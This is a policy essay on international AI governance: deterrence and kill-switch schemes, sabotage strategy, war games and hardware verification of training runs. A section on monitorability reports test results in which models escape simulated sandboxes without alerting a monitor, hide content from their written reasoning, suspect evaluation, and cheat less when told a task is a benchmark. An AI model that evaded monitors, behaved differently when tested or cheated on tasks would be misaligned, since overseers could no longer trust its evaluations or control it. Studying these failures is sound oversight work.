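The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would give members more power to stop a joint project. An international organization would gather most of the world's advanced computing power at one or a few remote, monitored sites and develop AI there. The organization would start with a strong executive modelled on that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries created in the early 1950s to run their coal and steel industries jointly. Countries would later regain control of more computing power through quotas, which could reflect population and need.

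The organization could punish a member by restricting its access to the best models, then to all advanced models and finally to computing power. Members would hold their own off-switches, which a minority of perhaps 30 percent could use even if the organization's managers objected. A state acting alone could halt the project only by attacking a site, which the proposal treats as a last resort for states with the military means.

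Letting 30 percent of members stop the project might work better than giving each member a veto or requiring a majority vote. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 20 members, so six can stop it. If each has a 10 percent chance in a given year of wanting to stop it for a bad reason, the chance of a needless halt is about 1 percent, compared with 88 percent if each member had a veto. Now suppose a real danger appears and each member has an even chance of recognizing it. At least six would recognize it 98 percent of the time, but a majority would only 41 percent of the time.

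These figures assume that members decide independently. But governments belong to alliances, and a bloc with 30 percent of the members could threaten a shutdown to get a larger quota. The off-switches would also have to keep working even if a host government seized a site. The hardest step may be the first, because the United States and China would have to give up control of most of their advanced chips before knowing whether the organization would treat them fairly. The proposal's author is uncertain whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

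### Telling a safe system from a dangerous one

An off-switch is useful only if members know when to use it, and licensing is useful only if the regulator can recognize a dangerous system. Testers rely mainly on what a model does and on the reasoning it writes down as it works. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

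Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested new models for AISI before their release. Their paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states the underlying problem: "Alignment is not solved".

According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. The more a model can work out without writing, the less a monitor can learn from its written reasoning. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of that reasoning when told to, though they still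 struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor watched their actions but couldn't see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32 percent.

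The Mythos figure comes from a pre-release version that AISI tested with its safeguards turned off. Even that version refused to attempt an escape in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

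Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, which may be the most troubling result for a body that certifies models. Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior, but peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that mentioning one did change the behavior of another Anthropic model. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task designed to tempt it, but in 7 percent when the instructions began by mentioning that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The experiment covered one artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

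If models do behave better in tests, more testing won't solve the problem. When a model passes all of 3,000 independent tests, an inspector can be about 95 percent confident that it fails such tests less than once in a thousand. The inspector still doesn't know how often the model fails when it doesn't detect a test.

Even a moderate loss of inspection accuracy would matter to a licensing body. Suppose one in ten of the systems that developers submit is dangerous, and inspectors approve all the safe ones and catch 90 percent of the dangerous ones. About 1 percent of licensed systems would then be dangerous, and the chance of at least one dangerous system among 20 licensed ones would be 20 percent. If inspectors caught only half of the dangerous systems, those figures would rise to about 5 percent and 66 percent.

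These findings also weaken Belfield's hope that tests will settle governments' disagreements about risk. A government that wanted to continue could point to good results, while a more cautious one could reply that the model had detected that it was being tested.

A failed test is strong evidence of danger, so a licensing body could refuse permission after a failure and allow only a small, reversible step after a pass. It could also set conditions that inspectors can check directly, such as limits on training compute, strong security and a ban on training methods that make a model's written reasoning less informative. Evaluators working inside the developer could examine training records as well as the finished model. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents as separate parts of oversight, which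 suggests that a licence should depend on all three. These measures would not certify a superintelligence as safe, but they would give the regulator more chances to notice a mistake before it became irreversible.

### Whether joint development would end the race

A single joint project could wait when test results are ambiguous, because no licensed competitor would overtake it. A national regulator would find waiting harder, since its country could lose the lead. Being able to wait is the best reason to build superintelligence jointly instead of licensing several projects.

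But Forethought's consortium would also speed up development by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise do. At the historical rate of improvement in methods, a tenfold increase in computation is worth about two years of progress. Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive earlier, but thinks this is worth it for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and restart.

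The trade is worthwhile only if the consortium stops when it should. Governments that had invested a trillion dollars would face pressure to show results. Pausing a training run is not one of the major decisions that require the founders' consent, so the United States could outvote partners who wanted a pause. Those partners would then have to give in or use a kill switch. MAGIC carries less of this risk, because its rules would forbid more capable models until the laboratory had proved the existing ones safe.

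How far either project removed the motive to race would depend on who stayed outside it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race with fewer teams is nearly always safer. Merging American and allied projects would help by reducing the number of teams, but China would then face one better-funded rival instead of several. Forethought would invite China to join, though not as a founder. It admits that its plan is less likely to include China than a project led by the United Nations, and that China's absence could lead to racing or conflict.

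Belfield compares private, national and American-led allied projects, and judges the allied one best for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. He judges it second to a national project for security and last for feasibility. Forethought adds that members of a coalition would insist on checks and balances because each would fear domination by the others.

That fear gives members a reason to restrain one another, but much less reason to protect outsiders. The nine founders of Forethought's consortium have about 9 percent of the world's population. Their joint control would still be safer than control by one government or company, because several members would have to agree to abuse it. Joint control and well-regulated private companies are closer in safety, because competing companies can also limit one another's power. Forethought's main doubts about its plan concern this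 alternative.

A project that included both the United States and China would do the most to end the race. Belfield thinks such a project is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has far more military value than particle physics and the risks of espionage and theft are very high.

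## Whether threats and sabotage could stop a violator

As long as the United States and China develop AI separately, any agreement between them needs a way to stop a member that breaks it. The other members have to detect the violation, prove it, decide what to do, act, and wait for the action to take effect, all within the breakout time.

### Racing the breakout time

Suppose a government secretly uses 100,000 H100s for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. At full speed the run would take about 116 days. With the invented figures below, the other members would need 106 days to stop it:

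| Step | Days needed | Days since the run began |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion: someone notices unusual activity | 45 | 45 |
| Proof: inspectors or spies confirm what it is | 30 | 75 |
| Decision: governments agree on a response | 14 | 89 |
| Response: they carry it out | 7 | 96 |
| Effect: the run stops | 10 | 106 |

A ten-day margin is easily lost. With twice as many chips, the run would take 58 days, and the violator would finish while the others were still looking for proof. But chips rarely run at full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, the original run would take about 290 days, and the finished model might need more work before it gave its owner any advantage.

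Governments can save time by acting on weaker evidence or by acting alone, as MIRI's draft treaty would allow in an emergency. Either shortcut makes a mistaken attack more likely.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states already deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state that tries to achieve AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

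On this argument, a rival's superintelligence would be dangerous whether or not the rival kept control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that promises of peaceful use would not help. American promises, for example, would not reassure Russia. Every state able to disable such a project therefore has a reason to do so early, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start one.

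States could respond to a violator in escalating steps, first spying on its project, then moving to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the other side a chance to back down and shows that the attacker is serious.

Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect deterrence through threats of sabotage to remain stable without effort. States would need to tell each other which projects they consider intolerable, and to distinguish those from ordinary AI services. They would also need the ability to watch and disrupt a rival's work. States should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals think they are preparing to seek dominance. Inspections could gradually replace some of the spying.

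Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground. They also say that security at most AI companies is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

States may be able to disrupt a rival's project, but there is little evidence that the prospect already deters anyone. In April 2025, David Abecassis asked in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* why states were not already threatening or sabotaging one another's AI projects, beyond restricting chip exports. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think in these terms. American officials assume they can stay ahead, while Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting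 AI to use matters as much as having the best model. American companies are still openly trying to build superintelligence. A defender of MAIM could reply that none of them has yet done anything that would provoke an attack, but that makes it important to know what would provoke one.

### Knowing when to act

A red line is an action that a state has warned will bring a response. Hendrycks and Khoja's main proposed red line is "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs develop the next generation of AI without human researchers. They distinguish this from AI merely helping people do research.

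That distinction is hard to police because a developer can hand research over to AI a little at a time. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, because no single step seems to justify an attack. The problem is no longer hypothetical. Amodei and Kapoor's team disagree about how much research AI can already do, even though both can use the models. A foreign intelligence agency will therefore struggle to tell when a developer no longer needs human researchers.

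Abecassis also objects that waiting for a recursion means reacting as late as possible, perhaps too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. Whether MAIM can work depends on how long it takes, since the 106-day response above would stop a recursion that needed a year but not one that needed six weeks.

They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Vagueness can discourage a state from going up to the limit. But a company can automate its research without any visible event, unlike a power grid failure, which everybody notices.

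Even a clear line is useful only if other states can see a project cross it. Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that watching chips and data centres may not be enough, because better algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, partly because its developers had needed much less hardware than American companies did. A project's work may also be spread over many laboratories and sites. More intensive spying is risky because a state that can see how close its rival is to superintelligence may also be able to steal what it needs to catch up.

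A state could miss a real bid for superintelligence or mistake a harmless project for one. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones because most large AI projects are not such bids. Suppose an agency watches 50 projects, one of which is a real bid. If it recognizes real bids 90 percent of the time and wrongly suspects 5 percent of the other projects, about 73 percent of its alarms will be false. If inspections help it wrongly suspect only 0.5 percent of the other projects, about 21 percent of its alarms will be false.

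### Whether an attack would stop the project

Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which means convincing a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which means convincing it that it will be worse off even if the project succeeds. Sabotaging a training run is a form of denial, which strategists often consider more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. But denial has to be nearly certain to work when a successful project would bring world dominance.

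Past sabotage has been far from reliable. According to Abecassis, the computer worm Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have. If an attack destroyed 11 percent of the chips in a 100-day training run, the run would take about 112 days, and doubling its length would require destroying half the chips. Developers can also return to a saved copy of a model, rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

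Repeated attacks would delay a project more than a single attack. Suppose a project needs a year of undisturbed work, and every three months an attack undoes two months of it. The project would then take 30 months instead of 12. If each attack undid all three months, it would never finish. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) conclude that deterrence might hold back the most advanced systems for a while but is unlikely to halt progress permanently.

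Another objection, from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, is that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed. In the earlier formula for deterrence, this makes L, the extra loss from being caught, close to zero, so only certain failure would deter a state. The real loss would be larger, because an attack could also destroy expensive hardware that the state was using for permitted purposes. But a government that believed superintelligence would secure its future might still risk that hardware.

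Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if a rival keeps going. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. Threats tied to especially dangerous methods, such as recursion, would also give it a reason to choose safer ones. And if it ignored milder attacks and refused to negotiate, other states would know its intentions and could justify a stronger response. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to gain time, but it gives less support to the hope that threats would deter every state from trying to build superintelligence.

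### Escalation and the temptation to strike first

Threats against more than the project itself could make up for the weakness of sabotage, but they are also more likely to start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war and leave the American project alone.

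Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that appears harmless. Leaders who have never dealt with superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and his colleagues think a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. A threat to attack would be most believable if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, but that is also when an attack would have the least time to work.

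Leaders might not need to take that risk if nuclear deterrence can survive superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that it can, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He says even very advanced AI is unlikely to give a state high confidence that it could destroy all of a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in one attack. The opponent could use decoys, move its missiles unpredictably or deliver bombs by other means, and the attacker could never test its plan in real conditions. If Fearon is right, winning the race is worth less and other states could still threaten the winner. But a violator with nuclear weapons could also deter other states from attacking its data centres.

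In the same volume, Karl Mueller observes that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power AI will bring. He also suggests that China may prefer to let the United States develop the technology first, then copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, China would have little reason to destroy American projects, though it would have good reason to spy on them.

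Arnold describes how fear could lead to an attack. Each side expects the other to strike if it believes superintelligence is close, so each wants to strike first. A side that waits for better evidence may act too late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage may become harder as AI improves computer security. If missiles were eventually the only threat left, the situation would be dangerously unstable.

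Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race itself. Without MAIM, they argue, states would still fear one another's projects but would have fewer agreed ways to show it. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but under MAIM states would also prepare attacks and leave their data centres exposed, which would make striking first easier.

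Mazarr instead proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect both their AI industries and the rest of society. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking it.

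Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will emerge unevenly and through many small steps, so no side will suddenly become all-powerful. If he is right, his plan offers much of the stability of MAIM with less risk of war. If he is wrong, it would make a dangerous project harder to stop, because data centres that could survive an unjustified attack would also survive a justified one.

### How players behave in war games

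No government is known to have faced this decision, so researchers have asked people to act it out. The largest published set of exercises uses a game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

In the tabletop version, two teams play states and two play multinational technology companies. On each turn, every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions and how to divide its AI research. A facilitator then works out the results of all the moves together. Each team has a budget and scores for its military, cyber and "soft" power. Research follows a fixed "technology tree", which sets out the discoveries a team needs before it can build each application.

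International agreements emerged repeatedly in these games, but so did challenges to their robustness. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the companies tended to emphasize safety to governments but often gave it less priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to try to stop the leader from releasing a transformative AI. The facilitators found that disrupting the chip supply slowed progress but did not stop it, and made the situation less stable.

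Abecassis reports a similar pattern from tabletop exercises, including one based on the AI 2027 scenario. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. He had not yet seen even unrestricted cyberattacks or physical strikes halt AI development in a game, though he calls this a limited sample.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises examine the decision inside one government. Players act as members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the president's most senior security officials. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the meeting, staff present possible responses to a crisis, and the players recommend one to the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario.

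*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another game, in which the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. In a real crisis, a government might therefore cut the time for gathering proof before anything else.

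Games like these can reveal steps that planners have forgotten and show how a sensible person might come to order an attack, but they can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is. Intelligence Rising was built around a race and meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it is not surprising that dangerous races appeared. Its published lessons are patterns that three senior facilitators noticed. RAND's format has no Chinese government team that could surprise the American players. Four runs are also very few, since an outcome that occurs in half of all games would appear in all four about 6 percent of the time.

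A game cannot test whether sabotage would work, because the rules or the facilitator decide how much damage an attack does. Abecassis's observation that nobody managed to halt AI development therefore partly reflects what the designers believed. The players' choices are better evidence, and they suggest that states might well attack one another's projects, even though the prospect of attack had not prevented the race.

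### Threats as part of a treaty

MAIM's supporters present it as a way towards an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja say its simplest forms need no new treaty, but its more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. They think rivals that distrust each other are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations.

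Abecassis finds the plan for obtaining inspections circular. A state is supposed to obtain them by threatening sabotage, but it needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could threaten other targets until the rival admitted inspectors, but this would be blackmail, which states have good reason to resist. A treaty avoids the problem if governments accept inspections for other reasons, such as fear of losing control of AI.

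A treaty could also move the red line to something easier to detect. Abecassis suggests watching the factories that make advanced chips, or the concentration of chips in data centres, and acting well before anyone automates AI research. This would delay some of AI's benefits but give the other members more time to respond. Members would also have agreed in advance what counted as a violation, so an attack on a violator would be less likely to look like the start of a war.

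Deterrence of this kind therefore works better as a treaty's last resort than as a substitute for one. Without a treaty, it has to rely on uncertain intelligence and a disputed red line. But if no threat backed the treaty, a determined violator could ignore the inspectors' report. Threats could also help against a builder outside the treaty.

### Slower and gentler penalties

A treaty's members would have other penalties to try first. The speeds in this table are rough judgements, counted from the day the members decide to act:

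| Penalty | Time before it affects a training run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and financial sanctions | Months or years | The violator may think superintelligence is worth the cost |
| Refusing to supply chips | Months or years | Existing chips keep working |
| Cyberattacks and covert sabotage | Days to months | They usually only delay the project |
| Military attack on data centres | Hours to weeks | It could start a war between nuclear powers |
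| Collective off-switches | Minutes to days | They work only on chips that have them |

Sanctions and chip denial are too slow to interrupt a run that lasts four months, but they could deter a violation that takes years. Suppose a violator and the other members start with equal computing power. If the others double theirs every six months while the violator can't add any, they will have 16 times as much as the violator after two years. Chip denial is much less effective if the violator can make its own chips, as China increasingly can.

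Off-switches are reversible as well as fast. If a suspicion turns out to be wrong, members can turn the chips back on and the owner has lost some working time, whereas a missile strike can't be undone. Members could therefore use the switches on suspicion and look for proof afterwards. In the 106-day example, members would still need 45 days to become suspicious and 14 to decide, but the run could stop on about day 59.

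To gain that time, governments would have to accept the switches before any crisis. The switches would also become a target, because anyone who gained control of them could shut down a country's AI services. A covert builder would prefer chips without switches, so members would still need a way to find those chips and a stronger penalty for using them.

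## Experiments on checking what known chips are doing

Members have to detect a violation before they can punish it. Declared data centres are the easiest place to look, but even there the chips look the same whether they are training a forbidden model or doing permitted work, such as inference (running a finished model to answer users' questions).

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into parts. At a declared site, inspectors have to establish that the chips did the work the operator reported, that this work followed the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. Finding undeclared sites is a separate problem. Inspections also have to keep the operator's model weights, data and code secret, or the operator will have good reason to refuse inspection. A cheater needs only one gap, and even an inspector who checked every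 reported training run perfectly would miss an unreported one.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that much of the later research builds on. At random moments, software built into each chip would copy the part of the model's weights held on that chip and compute a hash of it. A hash is a short code that identifies the data, because nobody could feasibly find different data that produced the same code. The operator would also keep a transcript of each training run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals.

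Inspectors would then pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the operator would have to produce the matching weights and the transcript of the run that created them. To test a transcript, inspectors would start from one saved copy of the weights, repeat the training up to the next saved copy, and check whether the two results roughly matched. They would repeat only a few segments, because repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original.

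They would do this in a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides have secured. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors supply and guard the machines, while the operator controls what information leaves them. Only a short result, such as pass or fail, comes out.

Checking a sample can be surprisingly effective. If a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

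1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 percent of segments are false and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they check at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The total number of segments hardly affects this chance, so 300 checks work almost as well for a million segments as for 10,000.

This calculation assumes that inspectors recognize every false segment they check. If they recognized only half, the chance would fall to 78 percent, and they would need about 600 checks to restore it. Small violations are also much harder to find. If only one segment in 10,000 were false, 300 checks would have a 3 percent chance of finding one.

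Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine in person. Suppose they want a 90 percent chance of catching an illegal run within 30 days of its end, at a site with 100,000 H100s. They would need to examine about 60 chips a year if the limit were 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and about 770 if it were 10^25. Shavit's formula gives about 7,600 for MIRI's limit of 10^24. One inspector could probably examine at least 1,000 chips a year, so even MIRI's limit would require only about eight inspectors. The 90 percent chance applies only to runs at least twice as large as the limit, though inspectors could compensate by using a lower figure in the calculation.

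A forged transcript is a more serious problem. Researchers have already fooled an earlier method of this kind, and Shavit left finding a provably secure one to future work. Baker and colleagues list extra tests that would make forgery harder, but experiments with them have been limited. Shavit's software also could not reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring. Several of the 2026 experiments test ways to make that distinction.

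### Recording network traffic

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays on the data centre's internal network, where nobody outside can see it. Inspectors would therefore need recording devices, called network taps, on site. Taps between individual chips could reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues warn that manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the chips to allow them.

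Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing a device where the data centre connects to the outside world. The device would fingerprint all data entering or leaving. The operator would store the data itself, and inspectors could later demand any piece of it. A secure facility would check that piece against its fingerprint and repeat the computation that had supposedly produced it. Making 3,200 random checks would give inspectors a calculated 96 percent chance of exposing an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand.

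Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other controlled. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any electronics, would give the operator a copy of every signal sent to the inspectors, so the operator could confirm that the inspectors received only fingerprints. When the device needed a random number, each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two.

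Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it, and they say it needs testing. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They argue that existing components are fast enough for sites with more than 100,000 chips, and that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

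Some information could still get out. In the worst case considered, an operator with 200,000 chips could smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making models' answers exactly repeatable would stop most of this leak, and other researchers have recently made progress on that. A second leak would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, or roughly one sentence of text. That is too slow for stealing a model, but one sentence of advice from a secret superintelligence could be very valuable. The device also can't prevent hidden training inside the site, though it can make the results harder to take out.

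### Measuring power and current

Every operation uses electricity, so inspectors can use their own meter to collect evidence the operator can't rewrite. But the energy per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the numbers involved and the chip's settings, all of which the operator controls.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computation this uncertainty could hide. Suppose the operator has declared D operations, and each could plausibly have used between r_low and r_high joules. Let E be the uncertainty about the energy that goes on cooling, idling and other overheads, and let r_hidden be the least energy that a hidden operation could use. The largest number of hidden operations that the meter can't rule out is then

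[D × (r_high − r_low) + E] / r_hidden

provided that they fit into the time the declared work leaves free. For example, suppose 100 declared operations might have used between 1 and 1.5 joules each, a hidden operation uses at least 1 joule, and E is zero. The meter can't rule out 50 hidden operations. If inspectors could narrow the range to between 1 and 1.05 joules, it would miss at most five.

Kimpson and his colleagues then measured these quantities on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. In the worst case, inspectors using only the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity for declared work. This bound combines every assumption that favors a cheater, and a real machine may not be able to satisfy them all at once. But a schedule designed to evade the meter still hid work equal to at least 41 percent of that capacity. The bound fell to 5.9 percent when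 inspectors could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepted other restrictions.

Whether 5.9 percent is good enough depends on the treaty's limit. If the same figure applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, the operator could hide the equivalent of 5,900 H100s. At full speed, 5,900 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two days, but would take more than five years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10^27.

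A chip's power use can also show what kind of work it is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 other conditions, from ordinary computing tasks to an idle chip. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

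They then recorded 680 examples of training disguised in four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught three of the four disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but the hardest only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that checks for a distinctive stage of training raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by between 28 and 69 percent, which would lengthen the violator's 116-day run in the earlier example to between 161 and 378 days and give the other members more time to stop it.

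Software of this kind has to learn from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work and treated anything unlike it as suspicious. Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of current readings from one H200. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

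These results are excellent, but the test was fairly easy. The chip was idle for about 95 percent of those 8.8 hours, and the model had only 168 million weights. Kimpson also left out the type of disguise that had most reduced detection in earlier studies, and did not let the simulated cheater adapt to the detector.

The method also depends on complete, uncontaminated reference recordings. If inspectors forget to record one of the permitted tasks, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which they will notice. But if the operator contaminates the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. In one test, contaminating about 5 percent of one set of recordings was enough. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and regularly test the monitor with training they know about.

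A single power meter for a whole site would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Such a meter might detect large training runs, because the chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on simulated data. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

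Of the eight ways of hiding training tested, only one defeated the method. It concealed training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale experiments, hiding training this way took about two to four times as much computation to reach the same result. Nobody yet knows how well the method would work at a real data centre. It also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm would set it off.

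### Mechanisms on the chip

AI chips already measure their own power, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine such readings, taken once a second, from nine types of Nvidia chip. Over 1,404 runs, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the other work as training.

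They also spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the software to catch them. The software averaged about 92 percent accuracy on types of disguise it had not learned from, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent in the hardest cases. The readings cost nothing to collect and reveal no model weights or data. However, they pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could fake them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that future chips will protect the readings from tampering.

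Other features could record exactly what a chip ran. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could keep a log for inspectors. Confidential Computing lets several parties put encrypted data into an agreed program and get back only the result. AISI has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, running safety evaluations without exposing confidential information.

Baker and colleagues expect chip features to eventually give the most precise picture of what chips are doing, but they doubt that present chips are secure enough. In 2024 researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in related security features from Intel and AMD, two large chipmakers. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to trust the features in each other's chips.

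### Cameras and resident inspectors

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none left. Inspectors who stayed at the site could also protect meters and network taps from tampering. Governments could start this almost immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

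A camera can't show what a chip is computing, so Baker and colleagues treat cameras and visits as supplements to stronger methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to make physical inspection more useful. The operator could divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry answers to users, but not the much larger amount of data that many groups would exchange to train one model together. Inspectors could then check cables and network equipment instead of trying to interpret computations.

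This would work much better with a high compute limit than with a low one. A group of 128 H100s running at full speed would need about 250 years to perform 10^27 FLOP, but only about 90 days to perform 10^24. Better methods for training over slow connections would also make it less effective.

### Six layers of checks

Since every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six "layers". Each should eventually be able to check every part of the inspectors' task by itself:

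| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A log of what each chip ran | Present chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data that doesn't match the declared work | The most complete version needs redesigned hardware |
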